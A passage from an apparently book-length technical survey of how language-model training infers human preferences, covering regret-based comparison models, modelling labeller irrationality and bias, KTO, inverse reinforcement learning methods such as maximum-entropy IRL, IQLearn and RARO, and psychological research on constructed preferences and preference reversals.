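where V is the total reward that the best behaviour would earn from that point onwards. Consider a robot five steps from its goal that loses one point per step. If it takes two steps towards the goal, its regret is 5 less than zero minus the sum of −2 and −3, which comes to 0. If it takes two steps away, its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7), or 4. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the older model predicts an even split. With b = 1, the regret model predicts that people prefer the first clip 98 per cent of the time.

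The older model can also learn the opposite of the intended goal. If every step earned one point instead of losing one, comparisons between clips of equal length would come out the same, but the best strategy would be never to reach the goal. Knox and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data that follow the regret model, training recovers a reward under which the best behaviour is the intended one.

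The researchers tested both models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who compared clips of a delivery van on a grid. They first taught the participants what each event was worth in dollars. On held-out preferences, the regret model had an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for always predicting 50–50. With small subsets of the training data, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With larger subsets, both models did so every time. The test was fairly favourable to the older total-reward model, because the researchers had collected some of the clips specifically to help it.

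For a chatbot that answers a single question, the two models are equivalent. Both answers start from the same prompt and end the task, so V(start) cancels and V(end) is zero, which leaves the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. The models differ in longer conversations, where a clarifying question may be worth little in itself but lead to a much better answer later. A labeller who thinks ahead will give the question credit for that.

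*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the developer assumes they judge by total reward. The fitted score is then the optimal advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. The best action has an advantage of zero and all others have negative advantages, so a program that picks the highest score at each step behaves optimally. RLHF for chatbots usually treats an answer as a single step, so the mistaken assumption may do little harm there.

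### False beliefs and temptation

Regret still assumes that people recognise good behaviour when they see it. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) modelled people who act on false beliefs or give in to temptation. They represented temptation by hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55, so $100 today is better. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, slightly more than the $3.23 for $100 in 30 days. Someone who plans a month ahead to wait for the larger sum will therefore change their mind on day 30, when the $100 is available immediately.

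In the main example from Evans and colleagues, a person walks through a small town to get lunch on three occasions. She eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. Under a model that allows only for random error, these choices imply that she prefers doughnuts. But on the day she ate at the café, she took a long route that didn't pass a doughnut shop. This makes sense if she prefers the café and knows she is easily tempted. Their program, which covered many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise, gave a 59 per cent probability that she preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54 per cent thought she preferred the café.

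That majority was slim, and agreement with human judges is a weak test when the judges may be wrong too. The experiment does show that the assumed kind of error matters a great deal, since the same three walks support opposite conclusions under different assumptions. The program also needed to know which routes the walker could have taken. This suggests that a similar model of labellers would need more information than a preference dataset provides, since the dataset records only which answer the labeller preferred.

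### Reward or irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a program could learn people's errors and preferences together, without assumptions about either. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

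Now define an opposite planner, −p, which does with any reward what p would do with its negative. If p is perfectly rational, −p always makes the worst possible choice. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

A perfectly rational person who wants R behaves exactly like a perfectly anti-rational person who wants the reverse. Someone who drinks coffee every morning may like coffee and reliably choose what she likes, or hate it and reliably choose what she hates. Observing her for longer cannot settle which is true, because both explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation. The formula for comparisons has the same problem, since b = 1 with a gap of 2 gives the same prediction as b = −1 with a gap of −2. RLHF avoids it by assuming that b is positive.

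When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing the signs of both adds almost nothing to that length, so simplicity cannot distinguish the rational explanation from the anti-rational one.

Favouring simple explanations can even lead to absurd ones. In one, the person wants nothing and her planner produces her actual behaviour whatever the reward. In another, her only goal is to do whatever she does. Specifying either takes little more than describing her behaviour, and no full explanation can be much shorter, because it must allow that behaviour to be computed. A believable explanation has to include more detail, such as why an irrelevant number distorts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay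 for wine.

The result about reversed signs is proven, provided the programming language can express simple operations briefly. The claim that believable explanations are more complex is a conjecture, supported by arguments about how varied human biases are and how much people disagree over what is rational.

### Testing modest assumptions

People routinely judge what others want and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that do not come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann called these normative assumptions and hoped that a small set would be enough to infer what people want.

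Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested two such sets of assumptions on simulated people moving around a grid. Both sets included the assumption that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks. One added the assumption that the person was close to rational, and the other that the observer knew the true reward on some of the tasks. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the person's planning, then used it to infer the reward from the person's behaviour.

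The researchers measured how much of the maximum reward a program could earn by acting on the preferences it inferred. Across 12 kinds of simulated person, the program earned 67 per cent on average if it assumed perfect rationality and 80 per cent if it assumed noisy rationality. When it learned the planner, it earned about 90 per cent if some rewards were known and about 85 per cent if it assumed near-rationality. Without that assumption, it earned between −4 and 3 per cent, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument predicts.

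The neural network could only approximate planning, which lowered its performance. For a perfectly rational person, the learned planners earned 86 or 87 per cent, while an exact planner earned 98. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss far outweighs the benefit of learning biases. That seems too pessimistic given their own data, since the exact planner earned 72 per cent on average and only 9 per cent with two of the noisy simulated people.

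In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) examined how accurate assumptions about people's mistakes have to be. They simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control, then inferred rewards from their behaviour. Treating a biased person as noisy could be worse than ignoring the behaviour. But assuming the right kind of bias, even with the wrong strength, often worked much better than assuming noise.

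They also found that bias can make behaviour more informative. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged the same way whatever the reward, so an observer learned almost nothing about which of four possible rewards the driver had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes swerved off the road to overtake, depending on how much speed mattered. Watching that driver removed about half the observer's uncertainty, provided the observer knew the driver was short-sighted.

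*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, such as whether to treat a patient who may be ill. A doctor who treats whenever the chance of illness is above 20 per cent is implicitly counting a missed case as four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, an observer can recover such a trade-off exactly, even if the person decides imperfectly.

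Modest assumptions are therefore enough in small, well-defined problems. The evidence from Shah and Chan and their colleagues comes from simulations in which the researchers knew the true reward and had programmed the biases. Nobody knows the true reward or the biases of a labeller who compares two essays.

### What developers did instead

In the training recipes discussed so far, developers try to prevent labellers' errors or discard them rather than model labellers' biases. InstructGPT's developers screened contractors partly by checking whether their rankings agreed with the researchers' own, and gave labellers written instructions. Christiano and colleagues let labellers mark two clips as impossible to compare and left those pairs out of the data.

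Even Knox and colleagues relied on screening, discarding data from participants who did poorly on a comprehension test or who preferred driving the van into a sheep to avoiding it. They also suspect that training and interface design can change whether people judge a decision by its quality or its outcome. Written guidelines work in a similar way, by bringing labellers' behaviour closer to the model's assumptions. Chan and colleagues, however, expected that learning people's biases would be easier than making people rational.

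Developers were probably sensible to choose screening for most commercial purposes, because it needs no theory of error and works with any training method. However, screening mainly removes careless or unusual labellers. Checking contractors against researchers will not reveal a bias that both groups share.

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues published in 2024, keeps part of the psychology of human error. It is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge risky outcomes. In this theory, people see an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, feel each further unit of gain or loss less, and give losses more weight than gains of the same size.

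KTO needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each answer, with no comparison. Let h be log(π/π₀) for the answer, as in DPO, and let z be a reference point based on how far the whole model has drifted. Training maximises the average of

λ₁·σ( β·(h − z) ) for good answers, and λ₂·σ( β·(z − h) ) for bad ones

The reference point and the flattening curve come from prospect theory. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ can represent loss aversion, but developers can also use them to balance unequal numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

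The flattening curve has the useful side effect of giving little influence to labels that strongly contradict the model, much as the 10 per cent error rate does. But unlike Evans and colleagues, who modelled human error in order to correct for it, KTO does not estimate anyone's bias or try to recover the preference behind it. Instead, it builds a simplified version of human psychology into the training objective. Prospect theory has therefore survived only in part, and none of the published recipes discussed so far uses KTO.

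### Lowering b for biased choices

In 2026 the rationality parameter returned in a form that can affect training. Earlier researchers had let b vary with the type of feedback, the labeller's expertise or the difficulty of the question. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own b, which is lower if an AI judge thinks the labeller's choice reflects a cognitive bias. With D for the judge's estimated probability of bias,

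b = σ( k·(θ − D) )

where θ is the level of suspicion at which b falls to a half and k controls how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a b of 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. When the reward model scores both answers equally, the first label has 20 times as much influence as the second.

The judge assesses the labeller's choice as well as the question. In one well-known trap, people read about Linda, a philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and are asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, although it cannot be more likely than the first. A labeller who avoids the trap keeps a high b, so the method does not discard every question that tends to mislead people.

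Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of multiple-choice questions, BRU (205 questions covering eight biases) and CogBias (about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases). For each question, they paired the correct answer with one that a biased person would give, and marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

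| Training | Correct on CogBias | Correct on BRU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 41% |
| Same b for every comparison | about 2% | 9–10% |
| b set by the AI judge | 68% | 49% |

The improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant on BRU, which had only 21 test questions. It was large on CogBias, where a second model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 46 to 60 per cent. Scores on a general test of truthfulness did not fall significantly.

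The comparison with a fixed b is less informative than it looks, because changing b for every comparison at once mainly rescales the rewards. Three quarters of the labels still favoured the wrong answer, so we would expect all four values the researchers tried (0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1) to fail, as they did. Training on the judge's own choice of the less biased answer would have been a stronger test, because the judge's verdicts were far more accurate than the labels it was correcting. It picked out the biased answer in 98 per cent of BRU pairs and 82 per cent of CogBias validation pairs.

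The method also used some knowledge of the correct answers. The researchers chose θ and k by how well they separated correct from biased preferences on validation data. On CogBias, they used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases the judge usually got wrong, and reversed its scores for those. The results depended heavily on how well the judge detected each bias. For the 21 biases it detected more than 85 per cent of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed b. For the four it detected less than 55 per cent of the time, accuracy rose by at most one point.

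The experiment involved no human labellers. The biased labels were constructed, every question had a correct answer, and each pair contained exactly one biased option. Real labellers' errors are mixed with legitimate differences in taste, and Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. The judge in effect supplies the normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed was necessary. Its verdict about Linda can be confirmed with probability theory, but there is no correct answer to show whether a labeller who prefers the warmer of two condolence letters has made a mistake.

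## Inferring rewards from demonstrations

Language-model developers use example answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to copy them. Roboticists also use examples for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which they infer the reward behind the behaviour and then train a program to pursue it in new situations. Language-model researchers have tried IRL several times, with some good recent results, but almost no published training recipes include it.

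### Too many rewards fit

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked which reward functions would make an expert's observed behavior optimal. With finitely many situations and actions, the answer is a list of inequalities. In every situation, the expert's action must lead to at least as much total reward, now and later, as any alternative. Krishnamurthy shows that these inequalities are linear in the unknown rewards, so standard software can solve them.

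Suppose a driver pays £3 to cross a toll bridge that saves her 15 minutes. She must value a minute at 20p or more. If she refuses to pay £6 for the same saving, she must value it at 40p or less. Any value in between explains her behaviour equally well. A reward function that gives zero to everything explains it just as well, because it makes every route equally good.

Ng and Russell therefore needed a rule for choosing among the solutions. One such rule, described in Mario Martin's lecture slides, is to pick the reward that makes the expert's action beat the second-best action by as much as possible. This excludes the zero reward, but the wide margin is the analyst's assumption, since the driver's choice of the bridge doesn't show that she strongly preferred it.

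Inconsistent behaviour causes another problem. If the driver pays the £3 on some days and refuses on others, only a value of exactly 20p a minute makes both choices optimal. With several inconsistent choices, there may be no sensible solution.

Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), partly avoided the ambiguity by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as journey time and tolls. A program whose average features match the expert's then earns the same total reward as the expert, whatever the weights are, so nobody has to identify the true reward. But many different mixtures of behaviour can have the same average features, so a programmer still had to choose among them.

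### Maximum-entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing the mixture with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability most evenly over the possible paths while still matching the expert's average features. When actions have predictable results, this gives

P(path) = exp( w·φ(path) ) / Z(w)

Here φ(path) lists the features of a path, such as its miles of motorway and number of left turns, and w contains their weights. Z(w) is the sum of the exponentials over all paths. The formula is the multinomial logit model from an earlier chapter, with whole paths as the options.

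The weights that fit best are those that make the demonstrated paths most probable. The log-probability of one path is w·φ(path) − log Z(w). The derivative of the first term with respect to w is the path's own features. The derivative of log Z(w) is the sum of P(path)·φ(path), which is the average of the features under the model. Averaged over all the demonstrations, the gradient is

(average features of the expert's paths) − (average features of the model's paths)

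If two routes differ only in that one includes 4 miles of motorway, and drivers choose that one on 75 per cent of trips, they average 3 motorway miles per trip. The zero reward no longer fits, because with a weight of zero the model splits its trips evenly and averages 2 miles. The gradient at that point is 3 − 2 = 1, so the weight rises to 0.27, where the model also averages 3 miles. The drivers' inconsistency is now useful too, because it determines the size of the weight. If they always took the motorway, the weight would grow without limit, as the score gap in a Bradley-Terry model does when the labels are certain.

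Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 12 weeks of location data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, which the researchers described with 22 features. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took. The fastest route shared 72 per cent, and the route predicted by an earlier margin-based method shared 75 per cent.

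The model also inherits the independence assumption of multinomial logit. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same turn. Their model assigns a third of the trips to each route. A rival model that predicts one turn at a time assigns 50 per cent to the separate route and 25 per cent to each of the others. They consider this a flaw, because the split depends on where the roads happen to branch. But if those two routes shared most of their length, the rival model's split would be more reasonable, by the red-bus argument from the earlier chapter.

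### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Economists had built a very similar model two decades earlier. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied how Harold Zurcher, the maintenance manager at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, repeatedly decided whether to keep an old engine running or replace it. A new engine is expensive but lowers later costs, so an analyst who ignored those savings might wrongly infer that Zurcher liked buying engines.

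Rust's approach is known as dynamic discrete choice. It assumes that each decision depends on its immediate reward, its future consequences and a random influence that the analyst cannot see. If the random influences follow the Gumbel distribution, a person in situation s takes action a with probability

P(a|s) = exp( Q(s,a) ) / Σ exp( Q(s,a′) )

where the sum covers all available actions a′, and Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows. Rust's algorithm has two loops. For each guess at Zurcher's costs, the inner loop works out when it would be best to replace an engine. The outer loop then adjusts the guess to make his actual decisions more probable.

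IRL researchers derived the same formula without assuming any hidden influences. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, they assumed that a person maximises total reward plus an entropy bonus, which favours varied behaviour. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) states that the two models are equivalent when the bonus has a weight of one.

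Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the two fields as having independent origins, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) had already called for more exchange between them. Maximum-entropy IRL was therefore largely a reinvention of an econometric model for a different purpose. IRL researchers mainly want to train a program to act, whereas economists mainly want to predict the effects of a change before it happens. In one study that Rawat and Rust describe, researchers estimated Danish car owners' preferences and used the result to simulate the effects of lower taxes on new cars.

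IRL can work on a large scale. Google researchers used it to train a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences for Google Maps from 110 million trips. Rawat and Rust report that this improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent, and they know of no larger published real-world application of IRL.

### Why text is different

IRL became popular in robotics partly because copying an expert's actions is fragile. A robot car that drifts slightly off course reaches positions where the expert never was, so it has no example to copy and may drift further. A program that has learned a reward can learn by practice to recover from such positions, provided it knows, or can discover by trial, what its actions do.

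Text generation looks like an easy case for inferring rewards because only the reward is missing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation in terms of control theory. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and taking an action always adds that token to the text.

But the benefit of practising recovery is smaller for language models. A language model can't delete a wrong token, so it can't return to the text an expert would have written, although researchers have experimented with a "backspace" token to allow this. Reasoning models can also recover by writing that an earlier step was wrong and trying again, so the argument against IRL is weaker for them than for models that answer immediately.

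SFT also gives developers much of what IRL offers. Suppose demonstrators write the good answer from an earlier chapter 65 per cent of the time and the dull one 35 per cent, while the starting model writes them 20 and 80 per cent of the time. SFT trains the model to match the 65–35 split directly. IRL with a KL penalty of strength β = 1 would infer a reward that, when used for training, produces that split. The good answer's reward must exceed the dull one's by log( (65/35) / (20/80) ), or about 2. Training the starting model on this reward with β = 1 then raises its share of good answers to 65 per cent, the same result that SFT reaches without inferring a reward.

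The reward becomes useful if developers train on it differently. Halving β would raise the probability of the good answer to 93 per cent, as before, so the model would be more consistent than the people it learned from. But developers can get some of this effect by sampling from the SFT model at a lower temperature, which favours its likelier answers.

The longer route takes a lot of computation. Maximum-entropy IRL needs the average features of the model's behaviour after every change to the reward weights. Ziebart and colleagues could calculate these averages on a road map, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible texts of 100 tokens. A developer therefore has to estimate the averages from generated samples and keep retraining the language model as the reward changes.

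Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, updates the reward and the program together. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the program's, and the program is rewarded for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. This avoids a full round of reinforcement learning for each new reward, but training can become unstable because each network keeps adapting to the other.

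Comparisons, unlike demonstrations, can also reward writing that is better than anything the labeller could produce. A labeller who can't write a good sonnet may still recognise the better of two written by the model. Developers who already used SFT to imitate demonstrations, and comparisons to improve on them, had little reason to add IRL.

### Fine-tuning with an extra penalty

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a cheaper way to use IRL. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from a method called inverse soft Q-learning, or IQLearn, and showed that it amounts to SFT with an added penalty. Leaving out discounting, the loss for each token a of a demonstration is

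−log π(a|s) + λ·( v(s) + log π(a|s) − v(s′) )²

where s is the text before the token and s′ the text after it. The first term is the ordinary SFT loss. In the second, v(s) estimates the value of continuing from s, and the model's own output scores provide this estimate. The expression in brackets is, apart from its scale, the reward that the model's probabilities imply for the token. The penalty keeps these implied rewards small, and setting λ to zero gives plain SFT.

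If v is 5 before the token and 4.8 after it, the penalty is zero when log π(a|s) is −0.2, a probability of 82 per cent. At a probability of 50 per cent, the bracket is −0.49 and its square is 0.24. The value after the token depends on the model's predicted continuation, so the penalty links each token to later ones, whereas ordinary SFT scores each token separately.

IQLearn needs only the demonstrations, so the model doesn't generate text during training. For a T5 model with 3 billion parameters, an SFT update took 1.0 seconds and an IQLearn update took 1.4. A GAIL update also took 1.4 seconds, but generating the samples it needs took another 1.8. GAIL was also unstable. Wulfmeier and colleagues had to start it from a model already trained with SFT, and found it very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2, a newer type of model.

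IQLearn slightly improved T5 models' news summaries and their accuracy on school mathematics problems. It had a larger effect on diversity, measured by how little a model's answers to the same prompt resembled one another. PaLM 2 models also improved at mathematics, summarising Reddit posts and translating from English to German, especially at low temperatures. With very little training data, SFT eventually overfitted and made the summaries worse, but IQLearn did not.

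Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that more varied answers could also give labellers better pairs to compare at the next stage of training, but they did not run RLHF afterwards to test this.

They checked whether the implied rewards measured quality, using a version of IQLearn that also trains on some of the model's own answers. For Reddit summaries, the correlation between an answer's total reward and a standard measure of overlap with a human summary was 0.64, compared with −0.05 for SFT. The correlation was 0.43 for translation, but only 0.17 for correct answers in mathematics. A reward learned from demonstrations can therefore contain useful information about quality, though less when quality depends only on the final number.

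### When learning a reward helps

If SFT and IRL can give the same result, it is unclear why anyone should learn a reward first. The same question arises when learning from comparisons, where DPO trains without a separate reward model. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the data used to train it. They prove that, under idealised conditions, training through a reward model and training directly on the data give the same result if the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of preferences.

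In practice, the reward model helped. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts in two ways, using the same comparisons and the same DPO loss. In one version they trained directly on the comparisons. In the other they first fitted a reward model, had the language model write 25 summaries of each post, and trained on the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. The version with a reward model had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher, whether they used all the comparisons or only a fraction.

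Their explanation is that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. The reward model therefore has a simpler task to learn from limited data, and reinforcement learning only has to find answers that score well. They compare this to a maze, where a program can recognise a successful path from the positions of the walls and the exit, but needs the right direction at every point to find its way from anywhere. Ng and Russell made the same argument for IRL in 2000, when they suggested that a reward function is often simpler than the behaviour it produces.

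Swamy and colleagues tested this by removing the difference in difficulty. When the summaries were only two words long, the reward model raised the win rate by about one percentage point at most. They also judged summaries by word overlap with a human-written reference. A reward model then has to encode the reference text, and a model that encodes the text could output it as the summary. Here the reward model did not help at all.

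These results support the explanation, but they come from one task, and Swamy and colleagues reached the explanation partly by ruling out others. Their experiments used comparisons, although they argue that the same reasoning applies to demonstrations. If so, IRL should be most useful for tasks such as proofs and long arguments, where checking is easier than writing and there are too few examples for SFT to learn the whole skill.

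### Whether RLHF is a form of IRL

Researchers disagree about what counts as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In their review, Sun and van der Schaar treat all of language-model alignment as IRL, including reward models fitted to human comparisons. By this definition, IRL is the core of RLHF and has clearly persisted. Jeon and colleagues' framework gives some support for grouping demonstrations with comparisons, because it treats both as noisy choices.

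Other researchers use the term more narrowly. Wulfmeier and colleagues say that RLHF is related to inverse RL but learns from pairs of answers instead of demonstrations. Even Sun and van der Schaar, in one table, list RLHF and DPO under "preference-based RL", separately from inverse RL.

The narrow definition, which excludes comparisons, is more useful for tracing what developers adopted. A demonstration records what one person produced but not the alternatives, while a comparison records how someone ranked two answers. Developers infer a reward from comparisons, but they have dropped the step of inferring one from demonstrations and instead train the model on those directly.

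### Learning to reason from examples

Interest in IRL has revived because many tasks have plenty of expert answers but no automatic checker to supply a reward. SFT on those answers doesn't teach a model to reason its way to them, because experts rarely write down all their thinking.

#### Rewards for reasoning steps

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) used examples that included the expert's reasoning. Its method, R-AIRL, trains a network to distinguish good reasoning from bad and uses the network's scores as rewards. A network that only had to separate the expert's text from the language model's could rely on differences in style, so the researchers counted the model's own reasoning as good when it reached the expert's answer, and added copies of the expert's reasoning with deliberate errors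 as bad examples.

Fanconi and colleagues tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of questions. R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of the nine combinations of model and question set. On school mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B answered 85.8 per cent of questions correctly after R-AIRL and 70.1 per cent after SFT. The comparison favours R-AIRL somewhat, because they tried three versions of it in each combination and counted the best. The versions also differed greatly in accuracy, and the same model got only 38.4 per cent right with a separate reward for every token.

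Using the learned reward to choose the highest-scoring of 16 answers also raised accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points, and its scores located the first mistake in a chain of reasoning with up to 86.1 per cent accuracy. Fanconi and colleagues say the method needs no external checker, but they sorted the model's reasoning by whether its final answer matched the expert's, much as a checker does for school mathematics. The method would be harder to apply to essays, because two good ones rarely match.

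#### RARO

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) presents RARO, a method derived from the maximum-entropy approach that needs only questions and expert answers. The derivation starts with the solution to the RLHF objective, π₀·exp(r/β)/Z, and looks for the reward that makes the expert answers most probable. The gradient has the same form as in Ziebart and colleagues' method. Training raises the reward of expert answers and lowers that of the model's own answers.

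In practice, a single language model plays two roles. As the writer, it reasons about a question and answers it. As the critic, it compares the writer's answer with the expert's and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns a reward for picking correctly, and the writer earns one when its answer is mistaken for the expert's. Each gets a smaller reward for a tie. The critic also trains on old answers so that it can still tell them from the expert's.

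The table compares RARO with the best alternative that needed no checker, and with reinforcement learning that used one. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and DeepMath is a collection of general mathematics problems. The figures for both are percentages of correct answers, while those for poetry show how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's.

| Task and model size | Best alternative | RARO | With a checker |
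|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |

RARO led by 13.7 points on Countdown, 8.2 on DeepMath with the largest model and 19.1 on poetry. On Countdown, the model also learned to try a combination and backtrack when the result was too high, although none of the examples showed this. But using a checker still worked clearly better on DeepMath, where judging an answer can be as hard as finding it.

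Each part of the method mattered. On DeepMath with the smallest model, accuracy fell from 41.3 to 36.9 per cent when the critic was given one answer at a time instead of a pair. It fell to 35.4 per cent, below the 35.7 per cent that SFT achieved, when the critic wasn't trained on old answers. Cai and colleagues have made adversarial training stable enough to work, but a developer who gets one component wrong could lose the whole benefit.

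RARO also shares a limit with other methods that imitate experts. The critic is rewarded for identifying the expert's answer, even if the writer's is better. A poem that was better than the expert's but recognisably different would therefore score badly, although a human labeller could prefer it.

#### Stronger judges

In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) used separate language models for the two roles. One writes answers, and the other estimates the probability that an answer came from the experts, which serves as the reward. The second model is not given the first model's reasoning. To keep the second model from improving too much faster than the first, the researchers skip some of its updates when it already identifies the source of most answers correctly.

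This method matched training with a checker on three tasks, including multiplying four-digit numbers. On a coding version of Countdown, a judge with 32 billion parameters produced better results than a checker after 4,000 training steps, and larger judges generally gave better rewards. This suggests that adversarial imitation had worked poorly on text partly because earlier discriminators were weak. A significant drawback is that training takes longer, because the judge has to learn to recognize correct answers, which a checker can do from the start.

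Bou and colleagues also trained a model to write summaries of grant proposals from their titles, using proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health as examples. Scientists and AI judges found its summaries harder to tell from real ones than those of leading general-purpose models. This shows that the model imitates well, but a summary can read like a funded proposal without describing good science.

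### Use in published recipes

None of the published recipes discussed so far uses IRL in the narrow sense, and R-AIRL, RARO and Bou and colleagues' method are not known to have been used to train a production model. Cai and colleagues leave larger models to future work. For tasks that are hard to check, rubrics are an alternative to IRL, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes them as the field's extension of checkable rewards. A developer can read and edit a rubric, whereas a reward inferred from examples is hidden inside a network.

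Rewards inferred from demonstrations may be easiest to add to existing training recipes when they are combined with checkable rewards. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains models with both. According to Bou and colleagues, a discriminator scores how closely an answer resembles the human examples, and the training program multiplies that score by the checker's result. A wrong answer gets no reward even if it closely resembles the examples, so the demonstrations affect only how the model writes its correct answers.

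## Preferences formed by the question

Developers who train models on comparisons or demonstrations usually assume that people have a preference before anyone asks about it. Lambert and colleagues list the existence of preferences as the first assumption behind RLHF. Since the 1960s, psychologists and survey researchers have found that people often form a preference while answering, so the question's wording and format influence what they say. Psychologists call these constructed preferences.

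### Preference reversals

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between pairs of bets such as these:

- **Safe bet:** a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1.
- **Long shot:** a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

Both bets are worth about $3.95 on average. An hour or so later, the students saw each bet on its own and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it, but 127 students, or 73 per cent, asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. 83 per cent of the students never did the opposite, which would be to choose the long shot and then ask more for the safe bet.

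Random mistakes can't explain this pattern. Suppose people truly prefer the safe bet with probability p, and misreport their preference at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated from the observed answers that p(1 − p) would have to be 0.295, but it can't exceed 0.25. The students also said their preferences were just as strong when they contradicted themselves as when they didn't.

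Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but not by enough. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the chance of winning matters more.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also ran a smaller experiment in which 14 students played for real money and answered every question three times. Before the final answers, the experimenter reminded them of their earlier ones. Eleven still contradicted themselves. The published paper includes part of an interview with a student who chose the safe bet all three times, yet priced it at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. Repeating only the choice question would have made him look perfectly reliable, because the contradiction appeared only when he priced the bets.

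In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also reported the effect among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then tried to eliminate it by offering special incentives, allowing people to say they were indifferent and having economists run the experiment, but the reversals remained. According to Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, other researchers eventually eliminated them in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People who label data for language models rarely get such feedback.

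### Framing and non-attitudes

Slovic's 1995 review connected these reversals to framing effects, in which people respond differently to two descriptions of the same option. For example, they make different choices when told that a treatment has a 90 per cent survival rate than when told that it has a 10 per cent mortality rate. Utility theory requires preferences to stay the same however the options are described and however the question is asked. Slovic concluded that when options are complex or unfamiliar, people often have no complete ranking to consult, so they build an answer from a convenient starting number, the most important attribute or whichever reason is easiest to defend.

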